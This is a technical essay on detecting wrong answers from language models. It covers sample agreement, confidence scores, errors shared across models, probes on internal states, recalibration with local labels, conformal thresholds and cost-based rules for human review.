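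The temperature affects how many errors count as repeated. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and the only other answer with probability 0.2. The chance that 15 samples all give the first answer is about 4% at that temperature and 40% at 0.5. Tan and colleagues would therefore probably have found fewer repeated errors at the higher temperature.

### Four combinations of consistency and confidence

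Chauhan sorts errors into four groups by whether the samples agree and whether a score based on token probabilities, such as P(True), is high. The groups' initials form the name DECK. The dartboard examples in the table are invented.

| Group | Example | Share of Llama-3-8B's wrong trivia answers | Share of all answers on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: samples vary, confidence is high | 18, 20 or 13, each with high confidence | 11% | 10–12% |
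| Entrenched: samples agree, confidence is high | 18 every time, with high confidence | 17% | 36–65% |
| Confabulation: samples vary, confidence is low | 18, 20 or 13, each with low confidence | 58% | 9–32% |
| Knotted: samples agree, confidence is low | 18 every time, with low confidence | 14% | 10–29% |

Agreement scores can detect drift and confabulation, and token probabilities can detect knotted errors and confabulation. Neither can detect entrenched errors. Chauhan argues that detecting these requires an independently trained judge model.

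The trivia column is calculated from Chauhan's counts for 205 wrong answers. The HaluEval column gives the range across Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each answered 500 questions. This column overstates how common entrenched errors are because it includes right answers, which tend to be consistent and confident. For GPT-4o, 65% of all answers were in the entrenched group and 30% were right. Even if every right answer was in that group, about half of the wrong answers were too. The same calculation gives at least 22% for Llama and 24% for Gemini.

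These shares depend on Chauhan's thresholds, which he chose for each model and dataset to best separate right answers from wrong ones. An "entrenched" answer only has to be above both thresholds, so its samples need not be identical.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Simhi and colleagues looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer correctly. They took trivia questions and real Google searches that the model had answered correctly in repeated attempts, and put one of two short texts before each question. In one text, a child asks for help with a school project. The other describes two students taking a hard test, with deliberate spelling mistakes. After they filtered out doubtful cases, the models got between 2% and 20% of these questions wrong, depending on the model, questions and added text.

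Three measures determined which errors counted as confident: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a set with equal numbers of each. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the confident side of the threshold.

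Instruction tuning made Mistral more confident in its errors. About 20% of the pretrained model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Confident errors also recurred more often than expected by chance. Of the questions that produced one with at least one of the two texts, 18% to 36% did so with both, compared with 3% to 13% expected by chance.

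The 10% to 40% figure is probably too high, because some of the "errors" look correct. Simhi and colleagues list six examples. In one, a model answers "species richness" when asked for the term for the number of different species in an area, which is correct. In another, it names Molly Parker as the actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. Parker played her in the 2018 series, but the reference answer comes from the original series.

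Errors of this kind are easier to catch than misconceptions. The model answered the bare question correctly, so a trust layer that resubmits the question without the surrounding text would often get a different answer. This wouldn't work for errors that the model makes however the question is presented, and Simhi and colleagues left those out of their study.

### Whether self-evaluation catches what agreement misses

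Tan and colleagues' AUROC of 0.66 for P(True) suggests that self-evaluation can catch some repeated errors, as the developers of BSDetector hoped.

In Chauhan's counts for Llama-3-8B, 300 of 500 trivia answers passed an agreement threshold, and 63 of those were wrong. P(True) flagged 28 of the 63 errors, along with 35 of the 237 right answers. Using it as a second check would have raised the accuracy of the answers that passed from 79% to 85%, but more than half of the answers it flagged were correct. The thresholds came from the same 500 questions, so results on new questions would probably be a little worse.

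Self-evaluation can also be misleading. Chauhan gave the models 500 questions with no known answer and counted a reply as right only if it admitted this. GPT-4o did so 9% of the time, and P(True) had an AUROC of 0.33, so it tended to rate invented answers above honest ones. Chauhan detected honest replies by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", so a reply that explained the problem in other words may have been counted as wrong. Still, without a good signal on such questions, it is safer to screen them out before scoring, as Chauhan recommends.

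Asking the model "Are you really sure?" may not help much. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that high-confidence errors tend to persist even when the model is given evidence against them. A model trained to state its own consistency as its confidence would also report high confidence in the errors it repeats, which agreement scores miss too.

### Asking a second model

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, argue that methods that detect errors from agreement among one model's answers are already close to their maximum accuracy. They recorded how strongly each of ten samples entailed each of the others, then trained a small neural network on labelled answers to predict errors from those numbers. The best existing agreement scores did almost as well as the network, which suggests that the comparisons contain little further information about errors.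 This limit applies only to methods that compare a model's samples for entailment. It does not cover averaged self-reports, which also use the model's stated confidence and beat agreement scores in Wang and Zhang's tests.

A second model raised the limit. Xue and colleagues drew ten answers from it too and compared them with the base model's answers. This improved detection even when the second model was weaker than the base model. A simple weighted average of disagreement within the base model and disagreement between the two models came close to the new limit. (The idea of checking against a second model is older. *SAC3* (2023) combined it with rewording the question.)

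To save computation, Xue and colleagues called the second model only when the base model's agreement score was neither high nor low. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, and calling it for 72% to 87% of questions achieved 95% of the gain. However, an error that the base model repeats has a high agreement score, so the second model is not called to check it.

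Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that those are the answers where a second opinion is most useful. Let $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity among the base model's answers, and $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. Their total uncertainty is

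$$1-\bar{s}_{\text{other}} = (1-\bar{s}_{\text{own}}) + (\bar{s}_{\text{own}}-\bar{s}_{\text{other}})$$

The first term on the right is disagreement within the base model, and the second is the extra disagreement between models. Suppose the base model outputs 18 in every sample, another model outputs 18 half the time and 16 the other half, and a third always outputs 16. If matching answers count as 1 and others as 0, $\bar{s}_{\text{own}}$ is 1 and $\bar{s}_{\text{other}}$ is 0.25. The total uncertainty is 0.75, all from the second term. An agreement score based only on the base model's samples would show no uncertainty.

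Hamidieh and colleagues combined results from ten tasks and looked at the 5% of answers where the base model's samples agreed most. In this group, disagreement between models was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Across all answers, taking two samples from each of five small models gave a higher average AUROC than taking ten from one. The gain was 0.13 to 0.15 on three tasks. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Like agreement scores, the method worked less well on questions with many valid answers.

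*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model to check an answer without generating any text. The second model processes the question and the base model's answer, and the score measures how low a probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the base model's own token entropy. On some trivia questions, however, Llama-3-8B's own token probabilities did better (0.885) than the score from Qwen (0.772). The method needs the second model's token probabilities for text it did not write, so it suits open models best.

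Adding a second model to the trust layer means the score no longer depends only on the base model's behaviour, so the sceptic's argument that the score contains no new knowledge doesn't apply. But the operator has to pay for two models, perhaps send users' questions to a second company, and recheck the threshold whenever either model changes. If the second model is much stronger, it may be simpler to show its answers instead.

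### How often different models share errors

A second model can only reveal a repeated error if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose a base model gives the same answer every time it is sampled on each of 1,000 questions, and 950 of those answers are right. A second, weaker model gives the same answer for 70% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. They agree on 670 answers, of which 665 (99.3%) are right. If the second model shares 30% of the errors instead, the accuracy of the answers they agree on falls to 97.8%. In both cases, the base model is right on most of the questions where they disagree, so its answers to those questions should be checked rather than rejected outright.

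Estimates of how often models share errors vary widely. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B repeated. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

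These results conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also included questions that only the base model got wrong. If the second model is wrong on half of the base model's repeated errors, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, the models share 60% of errors by the first count and 30% by the second. Multiple-choice questions also limit how many different mistakes models can make.

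How often a second model repeats the first model's errors depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models on the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when their designs differed. A second model may therefore be less useful as a check as both models improve.

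*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a set of about 12,000 that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Agreement this close could also mean that the answer key is wrong, so it is worth checking the key before counting these as model errors.

### Whether stronger models leave more repeated errors

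If better training mainly removes the errors that vary, repeated errors will make up a growing share of those that remain, and agreement scores will get worse at detecting the model's errors. Suppose a model makes 300 errors, 60 of them repeated, and its successor makes only 100, including the same 60. Using the average AUROC figures from Tan and colleagues, 0.46 for repeated errors and 0.88 for the others, semantic entropy's AUROC would fall from 0.80 for the first model to 0.63 for its successor.

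There is some evidence that repeated errors make up a larger share of mistakes in larger models, and that agreement scores detect errors less well in stronger models. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. In larger models, errors that varied between answers were much rarer, while the number of repeated errors was about the same or slightly higher. In Chauhan's 2026 tests on trivia, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B, but only about 0.65 for the stronger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

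However, the order reversed on questions about people and things of varying fame, where the best agreement score reached 0.67 for Llama, 0.77 for GPT-4o and 0.79 for Gemini. Label errors may also explain part of the drop on trivia. Chauhan marked an answer right only if it contained the reference text. Mistaken labels lower AUROC more when a model is usually right.

It is therefore unclear whether stronger models repeat a larger share of their errors. Tan and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence that they do, but it comes from models released in 2024. Chauhan's models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, and he measured how well scores detect errors, which is only indirect evidence of how many errors the models repeat.

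### Finding repeated errors by hand

An operator can measure how often the model makes confident mistakes by checking a random sample of the answers scored as most certain. Reviewing flagged answers won't reveal these mistakes, because repeated errors pass the detector.

Suppose the operator randomly samples 200 answers with scores above 0.95 and finds six errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 6%. If 50,000 answers a month score that high, about 1,500 are wrong. Finding no errors in the sample would suggest a rate below about 1.5%, but wouldn't prove it is zero.

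Whoever labels the sample should check each answer against a reliable source. A model judge without a source can make the same mistake as the base model, and Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. Labelers should also check that the answer is still true, since an old source may contain the same outdated fact as the model's answer.

The errors found this way usually suggest a remedy. A search tool can correct outdated facts, a clearer prompt can prevent misread questions, and a filter can catch questions with no answer before scoring. A second model may help with misconceptions.

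If repeated errors are rare, the operator can find more of them by labelling answers on which a second model disagrees. In the example with 1,000 answers and 10% shared errors, a random sample of 200 would contain about ten errors, while 200 answers picked from the disagreements would contain about 27. The operator still needs the random sample, because the disagreements leave out every error the two models share and can't be used to estimate how common errors are overall.

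## What labelled data from the place of use adds

Local data are questions from the place where people will use a system, with answers labelled right or wrong. A detector built without such data may be no more accurate than the base model.

Suppose two shops run chatbots on the same model, which was never given either shop's returns policy. One shop allows returns for 30 days and the other for 14. Asked how long a customer has to return an item, the model answers "30 days" in every sample, because many shops allow that. If the prompts are the same, so are the model's answers, stated confidence and token probabilities, and any trust score computed from them. A score based only on the model's behaviour therefore can't accept the answer at one shop and flag it at the other. The same limit applies to a hospital's rule on whether one nurse or two must check a dose of insulin. Extra samples are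 a good reply to the sceptic's general argument, but they don't help here because the missing fact isn't in the model.

Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions about a shop's own rules and gets 600 right, because the shop follows common practice on those points. If the score is unrelated to which rules are unusual, a threshold that flags 10% of the answers will flag about 60 right ones and 40 wrong ones. The detector's verdicts are 58% accurate, compared with 60% for the model's answers, and the answers that pass are still 60% accurate.

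Agreement scores can catch some invented answers to local questions. A model asked for the phone number of a hospital ward, for example, would probably invent a different number each time. But the score can miss an error when general practice suggests a plausible default, because the model may repeat that default. A detector with no local data may therefore work well or badly, and the operator can't tell which without labelling some answers. Giving the model the shop's policy to read is usually a better remedy for missing knowledge than any score, but the model can still misread it, so the operator still needs labels.

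### Correcting the scale

Labelled answers from the place of use can correct a score that ranks answers well but misstates how likely they are to be right. Suppose a chatbot's answers get only two scores, 0.95 and 0.80, and an operator labels 200 of the answers as right or wrong. Of the 120 answers with a score of 0.95, 84 (70%) are right. Of the 80 with a score of 0.80, 40 (50%) are right. The operator can then replace 0.95 with 0.70 and 0.80 with 0.50.

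Recalibration does this for scores of any value by fitting a rising curve to the labels. A common choice turns a score $c$ into

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $a$ is positive. In the example, $a = 0.54$ and $b = -0.75$ give the right values. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that sets $b$ to zero and fits only $a$. It leaves a score of 0.5 where it is and can't move any other score across that point, so it can't repair a score of 0.80 for answers that are right 30% of the time.

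Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, applied temperature scaling to GPT-4.1's ratings of its own answers. This cut the calibration error from 0.322 to 0.016 on real Google questions, but only from 0.325 to 0.183 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The difference may be because models get many SimpleQA questions wrong, and temperature scaling cannot move a rating from above 0.5 to below it.

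A rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change and the same answers pass at any given coverage. But with the curve, the operator knows how accurate the answers that pass a threshold will be. In the example, an operator who wanted 90% accuracy would learn that no threshold can provide it.

Recalibration can improve the ranking only by fitting a separate curve to each type of question. If answers scored 0.9 are right 95% of the time for billing questions and 60% of the time for technical ones, separate curves will move those billing answers above the technical ones. The ranking within each type stays the same.

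Fitting a curve with one or two adjustable numbers takes few labels, but small samples still leave some uncertainty. In the example, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for the 70% and about 11 for the 50%.

### Training a classifier on existing scores

Fitting a rising curve to the score keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot correct a score that ranks them badly. In that case, the operator needs a new signal or a classifier trained on labelled answers to combine the existing signals.

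Mbacke and colleagues built such a classifier for models that return only text. It combines a question's existing trust scores with the model's record on similar questions. It compares embeddings to find the 20 most similar labelled questions, then records how similar each one is to the new question and whether the model answered it correctly. A logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, or a random forest, which averages many decision trees, turns these inputs into a probability that the new answer is right.

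The table shows AUROC for GPT-4.1. The agreement column gives the best of four scores based on 20 samples. The last column is for a classifier that used only self-evaluation and the similar questions, so it didn't need the samples.

| Questions | Self-evaluation | Agreement | Full classifier | Classifier without samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| Real Google questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
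| SciQ (school science) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.894 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.667 |

The full classifier beat the better of the two existing scores by 0.01 to 0.06. With two smaller versions of GPT-4.1, its results ranged from 0.004 worse to 0.074 better. The classifier was well calibrated, with an error of at most 0.04 for all three models. These figures slightly overstate the classifier's performance, because Mbacke and colleagues report whichever of the two kinds of classifier did better.

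Comparing the first and last columns shows that similar past questions added little by themselves. They may be more useful to a company than on a public benchmark, whose questions cover thousands of unrelated subjects. Customers ask about the same warranty again and again, so local labels can reveal repeated errors. If the model was wrong on 18 of the 20 most similar questions, the classifier can give the next answer a low score even if every sample agrees.

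Labels don't guarantee a good classifier, however. Mbacke and colleagues also tested APRICOT, an earlier method that trains a neural network on the text of questions and answers. With default settings, APRICOT's AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, no better than chance.

### How many labels, and how far they carry

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested how many labels such classifiers need and how well they work on new questions. It combined agreement scores, token probabilities and self-evaluation for two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 2.5 models, on maths, factual questions, reading comprehension, code and long answers.

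The best combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 pairings of a model with a set of questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of maths problems, the AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.898, but most gains were smaller. Both were chosen with hindsight, the single score as the one that did best on the test questions and the combination as the best of four types.

On short answers, the simplest combinations often stopped improving after 100 to 200 labels, while random forests needed 300 to 500. Long answers required more labels because Chauhan and colleagues labelled each claim separately. The answers about rivers contained about 32 claims each, so even a tenth of that set meant about 1,600 labels. Combinations that used only the model's text did nearly as well as those that also used token probabilities, and on short answers they beat the best single text-only score in 19 of 20 tests.

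Chauhan and colleagues then trained each combination on one set of questions and tested it on a related set, such as a second collection of maths problems. The AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a combination trained on the second set. The transferred combination still beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests, tied in two and lost in three.

They did not test larger changes, such as training the classifier on maths and using it on factual questions, or training it on one model's answers and using it on another's. Their results for single scores suggest that changing the model would be risky. On SimpleQA, the best score from token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.842 for GPT-4o but only 0.542 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A classifier that learned to rely on token probabilities with GPT-4o would probably do badly with Gemini.

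### What a model learns about its own accuracy

A developer with access to a model's weights can train the model itself to predict when it will be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten small open models in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*. They found that training on one topic mostly did not teach the models to predict their accuracy on other topics.

Yax and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without reasoning first. Before answering, the models had to predict their accuracy, defined as the probability that a model gives to the correct option. The study also measured consistency, which is how strongly the model favours any one option. To calculate it, they divided the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options by the maximum possible entropy and subtracted the result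 from 1. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Yax and colleagues trained each model together with a probe, a small formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a confidence between 0 and 1. They excluded whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, from the training and tested the models on those. Before training, the percentages the models stated had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. This comparison overstates the effect of training, because it also switches from stated percentages to the probe's confidence.

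The trained confidence was often closer to consistency than to accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical topics left out of training, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high confidence on many questions where it almost always chose the same wrong option.

On easy multiplication, however, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Easy multiplication was not in the training questions, but harder multiplication and easy addition were, so the new questions were very similar to those used in training. When Yax and colleagues tested the models trained on arithmetic on medicine and academic subjects, their confidence followed consistency again.

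They found the same pattern when they measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the training questions. Confidence was closer to accuracy on similar questions and closer to consistency on dissimilar ones. The models learned consistency early in training. They learned accuracy later, and mostly for the training questions themselves. Yax and colleagues compare this to an observer who learns which topics a model is bad at by watching it answer questions, which is of little use on topics the observer hasn't seen it answer questions about.

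A probe trained on labels from other topics seems to give an operator little more information than an agreement score, although it needs only one pass through the model instead of ten samples. To learn where the model is consistently wrong, the operator needs labels on questions similar to the ones users ask.

This conclusion may not generalize, because the models were small and compressed, every question was multiple choice, and none of the answers involved reasoning. Similarity is also hard to separate from subject, because the arithmetic questions are both very similar to each other and unlike the rest. When Yax and colleagues placed the probe in the middle of the network, the correlation between distance from the training questions and whether confidence followed accuracy or consistency fell from 0.49 to 0.07. Confidence still followed consistency on medicine and academic subjects, but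 on arithmetic it no longer followed accuracy much more closely than consistency. So distance may not fully explain which of the two confidence follows.

### Probes and heads that read internal states

Other researchers leave the base model unchanged and train only a classifier on its internal state. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that a plain logistic regression on the hidden state achieved an average AUROC of 0.952 on three sets of questions and dialogues, matching or beating twelve more elaborate designs.

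Most of the signal came from one direction in the hidden state, the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers. Scoring answers by how far they lay along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing it reduced the classifier to chance. But the directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles to each other, so a direction learned from one dataset is little help in scoring answers from another.

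The 0.952 also comes from answers supplied by the datasets, not written by the models. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues used the direction they had learned from supplied answers to score 817 answers that the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, which is about chance. A trust layer scores the model's own answers, so an operator should train a probe on those.

Moving between subjects can be almost as damaging. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five small models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the other five. This was a severe test because the subjects differed in task as well as topic, and included trivia, legal cases, moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. Each classifier was also trained on only about 1,000 questions,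 with hundreds of thousands of neuron readings for each, so it could easily pick up quirks of one dataset.

Other transfer results are better. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports that on two other question sets, probes trained on trivia scored only 5 to 16 percentage points below probes trained on those sets. *Grounding Probes* (2026) used a second model to read answers based on supplied documents, and tested the probes on HaluEval without retraining them. The AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though the training data included summaries. The good result on question answering may partly reflect HaluEval's invented errors, which are easier to detect than natural ones.

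The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025), in which Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues trained an uncertainty head on biographies written by Mistral 7B and tested it on seven other topics. GPT-4o had labelled each claim in the biographies as supported or not. The head is a small network that reads the base model's token probabilities and its attention weights, which measure how much each token draws on earlier ones.

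The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision of the flags across all levels of recall. A random score would have an area about equal to the share of claims that are wrong, so each row needs its own baseline.

| Topic | Random score | Best score without labels | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (used for training) | 0.291 | 0.496 | 0.660 |
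| Cities | 0.205 | 0.368 | 0.487 |
| Movies | 0.099 | 0.267 | 0.466 |
| Inventions | 0.163 | 0.381 | 0.485 |
| Books | 0.110 | 0.171 | 0.395 |
| Artworks | 0.264 | 0.382 | 0.561 |
| Landmarks | 0.117 | 0.196 | 0.340 |
| Events | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.369 |

The head beat every score that doesn't use labels on every topic. A head trained on English biographies that Gemma 2 wrote also worked on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. Labelling the answers to 3,300 training prompts cost about $100 for each model, and running the head added about 5% to generation time.

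The new topics were still close to the old one, since every prompt asked for a factual text about something famous. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test answers, so the head may have scored better by learning GPT-4o's mistakes. A head also needs to be trained on answers from the model it checks. When Shelmanov and colleagues trained a head for Gemma 2 on text written by Mistral, it did much worse than one trained on Gemma's text, though still better than scores that use no labels.

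These studies suggest that a trained detector can work on a new topic if the task, answer style and base model stay the same. None tested this on a company's private rules, where missing knowledge may not be detectable from the model's internal state.

### Why the labels should include errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that labelled errors can make an impossible detection task possible in an idealized setting. The proof represents the truth as an unknown set of statements, $K$, from a list of candidate sets, and the model as the set $G$ of everything it can output. The model hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. The detector receives true statements one at a time, can check whether any statement belongs to $G$ or to any candidate set, and must eventually settle on the right verdict.

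Suppose a model claims that a company sells parts numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The real catalogue may also be endless, or it may stop somewhere. The detector receives only genuine part numbers, possibly with repeats. If the highest so far is 500, the catalogue may stop there, which would make part 501 a hallucination, or 501 may not have come up yet. To be eventually right about every catalogue that stops, the detector must at some point conclude that this one stops at 500 if no higher number appears. If 501 then appears, the detector has to change its verdict, and this can happen infinitely many times if the catalogue is endless.

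Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection from true statements alone is possible exactly when the detector could work out which candidate set is the truth. One direction of the proof is easy, because a detector that has identified $K$ can compare the model's outputs with it. For the other direction, they discard every candidate that lacks one of the true statements seen so far. They then run the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output, which exposes the candidates that contain too much. Mathematicians have known for decades that most infinite lists of candidate sets can't be identified this way. (The paper illustrates this with the multiples of each whole number, but those sets can be identified, because the smallest number that ever appears gives the answer. The theorem is unaffected.)

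Detection is always possible with labelled errors, because the detector eventually receives every statement labelled true or false and only has to check whether the model outputs any of the false ones. In the catalogue example, the label "there is no part 501" lets the detector identify a model that lists part 501 as hallucinating.

This is weaker evidence for the local-data argument than it may seem. The theorem is about whether a model ever makes an error, while a trust score estimates which answers are wrong. Detection in the theorem means reaching a verdict that is eventually certain for every candidate truth, so the theorem doesn't rule out a detector that is right 90% of the time. The positive result doesn't specify how many labels are enough, and the setting has no prompts. Karbasi and colleagues call labelled errors fundamentally necessary for detection to succeed, but scores that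 use no labels have often reached an AUROC of around 0.8 on public questions.

The result suggests collecting questions that each have one correct answer. Any answer that contradicts the correct one is an error, so an operator can run the model on these questions and get labelled examples of correct and incorrect answers. A list of true statements about a company is less useful because it doesn't show which other statements are false.

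### What 149 correct answers prove

An operator can also use labels to put an upper limit on the error rate without assuming anything about how the score works. Suppose the operator fixes a threshold, draws 149 answers at random from those that passed, and checks each one against a reliable source. If none is wrong, the operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of accepted answers are wrong.

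If a share $p$ of accepted answers is wrong, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains no errors is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.02$ and $n = 149$, this is 0.049. So if the true error rate were 2% or more, a sample of 149 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time. This is the smallest sample that meets the 5% threshold, since the chance with 148 answers is just over 5%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 answers without an error.

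If one of the 149 answers is wrong, the operator can claim only that the error rate is below about 3.1%. To claim a rate below 2% with one error allowed, the operator needs a sample of 236 answers.

A good system can easily fail this test. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a sample of 149 has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance is still only 47%. An operator who needs to show that the error rate is below 2% should either have a system with a much lower rate or plan for a larger sample.

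The operator also has to choose the threshold and the sample size before looking at the labels. Suppose someone tries ten systems, each with a true error rate of 2%, and checks a new sample for each. The chance that at least one sample contains no errors is about 40%, so reporting only that one would be misleading. The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted answers, so the rate could be much higher on a rare type of question, such as drug doses for children.

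### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to set a threshold that guarantees a limit on how often wrong answers are accepted. Suppose an operator labels a random sample of local answers and finds 99 wrong ones. The operator sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among these 99 and accepts only answers that score above it. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99. It is accepted only if it ranks in the top ten, so it has at most a 10% chance of being accepted.

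With $n$ wrong answers and an allowed pass rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the lowest. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The conformal guarantee limits the share of wrong answers that pass the threshold. It holds for any score, even a useless one, but a better score lets more right answers through. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and the threshold lets through ten of the 100 wrong ones. A good score might let through 540 of the right answers, so that 1.8% of the accepted answers are wrong. A score unrelated to correctness would let through only 90 right answers, and 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong, the same as with no detector. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is what the 149-answer test measures.

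The 10% is also an average over all the samples the operator might have labelled. With 99 wrong answers, the true pass rate for a particular threshold will usually be between about 5% and 16%.

Conformal prediction more often produces a set of answers. As Mbacke and colleagues explain, the set contains the right answer with a probability that the user chooses, and a larger set means more uncertainty. For the dartboard question, the set might be 16, 18 and 20. The method takes labelled questions, records the score of each correct answer, and sets a threshold low enough to include most of them. The method fails if the model often doesn't produce the right answer. For example, if the right answer does not appear in any sample for 15% of local questions, its score on those questions is zero, and a set with a 90% guarantee would have to include every possible answer.

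All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the labelled ones. More exactly, they assume exchangeability, which means that swapping a labelled case with a future one does not change the probabilities. Suppose the shop launches a new range of products, and the model confidently describes the old range when customers ask about the new one. If 40% of those wrong answers score above the threshold, four times as many get through as the guarantee allows, and the operator cannot detect this from the old labels. The assumption also fails if the provider updates the base model, or if the operator labelled only answers that customers had complained about. The 149-answer test is a little safer because it is valid for the period the sample came from, but applying its result to next month's answers requires the same assumption.

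## Setting a threshold and running the score in a live system

Whether to review an answer before showing it depends on what a wrong answer costs, what a review costs and how often the reviewer makes mistakes too. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) combines these in one rule. Suppose an answer is right with probability $q$, an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and a reviewed answer is still wrong with probability $r$. Showing the answer at once has an expected cost of $(1-q)L$, and reviewing it first has an expected cost of $c + rL$. Review is cheaper when

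$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}$$

### A worked threshold

For example, if a wrong answer costs a company $50, a review costs $5, and 4% of reviewed answers are still wrong, the threshold is $1 - 0.04 - 0.10 = 0.86$. The table shows a day's 1,000 answers, with calibrated scores that take only four values.

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Cost of showing one | Cost of reviewing one | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
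| 0.99 | 600 | 6 | $0.50 | $7 | −$6.50 |
| 0.90 | 240 | 24 | $5 | $7 | −$2 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 30 | $15 | $7 | $8 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 30 | $25 | $7 | $18 |

Showing everything costs $4,500 a day. Reviewing the 160 answers below the threshold reduces this to $2,620.

If the reviewers can handle only 100 answers a day, they should review all 60 with a score of 0.50 and 40 of those with a score of 0.70, for a total cost of $3,100. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that the best use of limited capacity is to review the cases with the largest expected saving, so each increase in capacity is worth less than the one before. Here, another 60 reviews would save $8 each, and any beyond that would lose money.

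Reviewing an answer with a higher score can save more than reviewing one with a lower score. If a mistake on one question would cost $500, showing an answer with a score of 0.90 costs $50 on average, and reviewing it costs $25. The review saves $25, so this answer should be reviewed before those with a score of 0.50.

The threshold can never be higher than the reviewer's accuracy, $1-r$, however serious the error. A reviewer who is wrong 4% of the time can't improve on answers that are right 97% of the time. Yu and colleagues checked this with a model that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. In theory, review would raise accuracy only if the reviewer was right more than 93% of the time, the model's own accuracy on the days sent for review. In simulations, review began to raise accuracy when the reviewer was right between 90% and 95% of the time.

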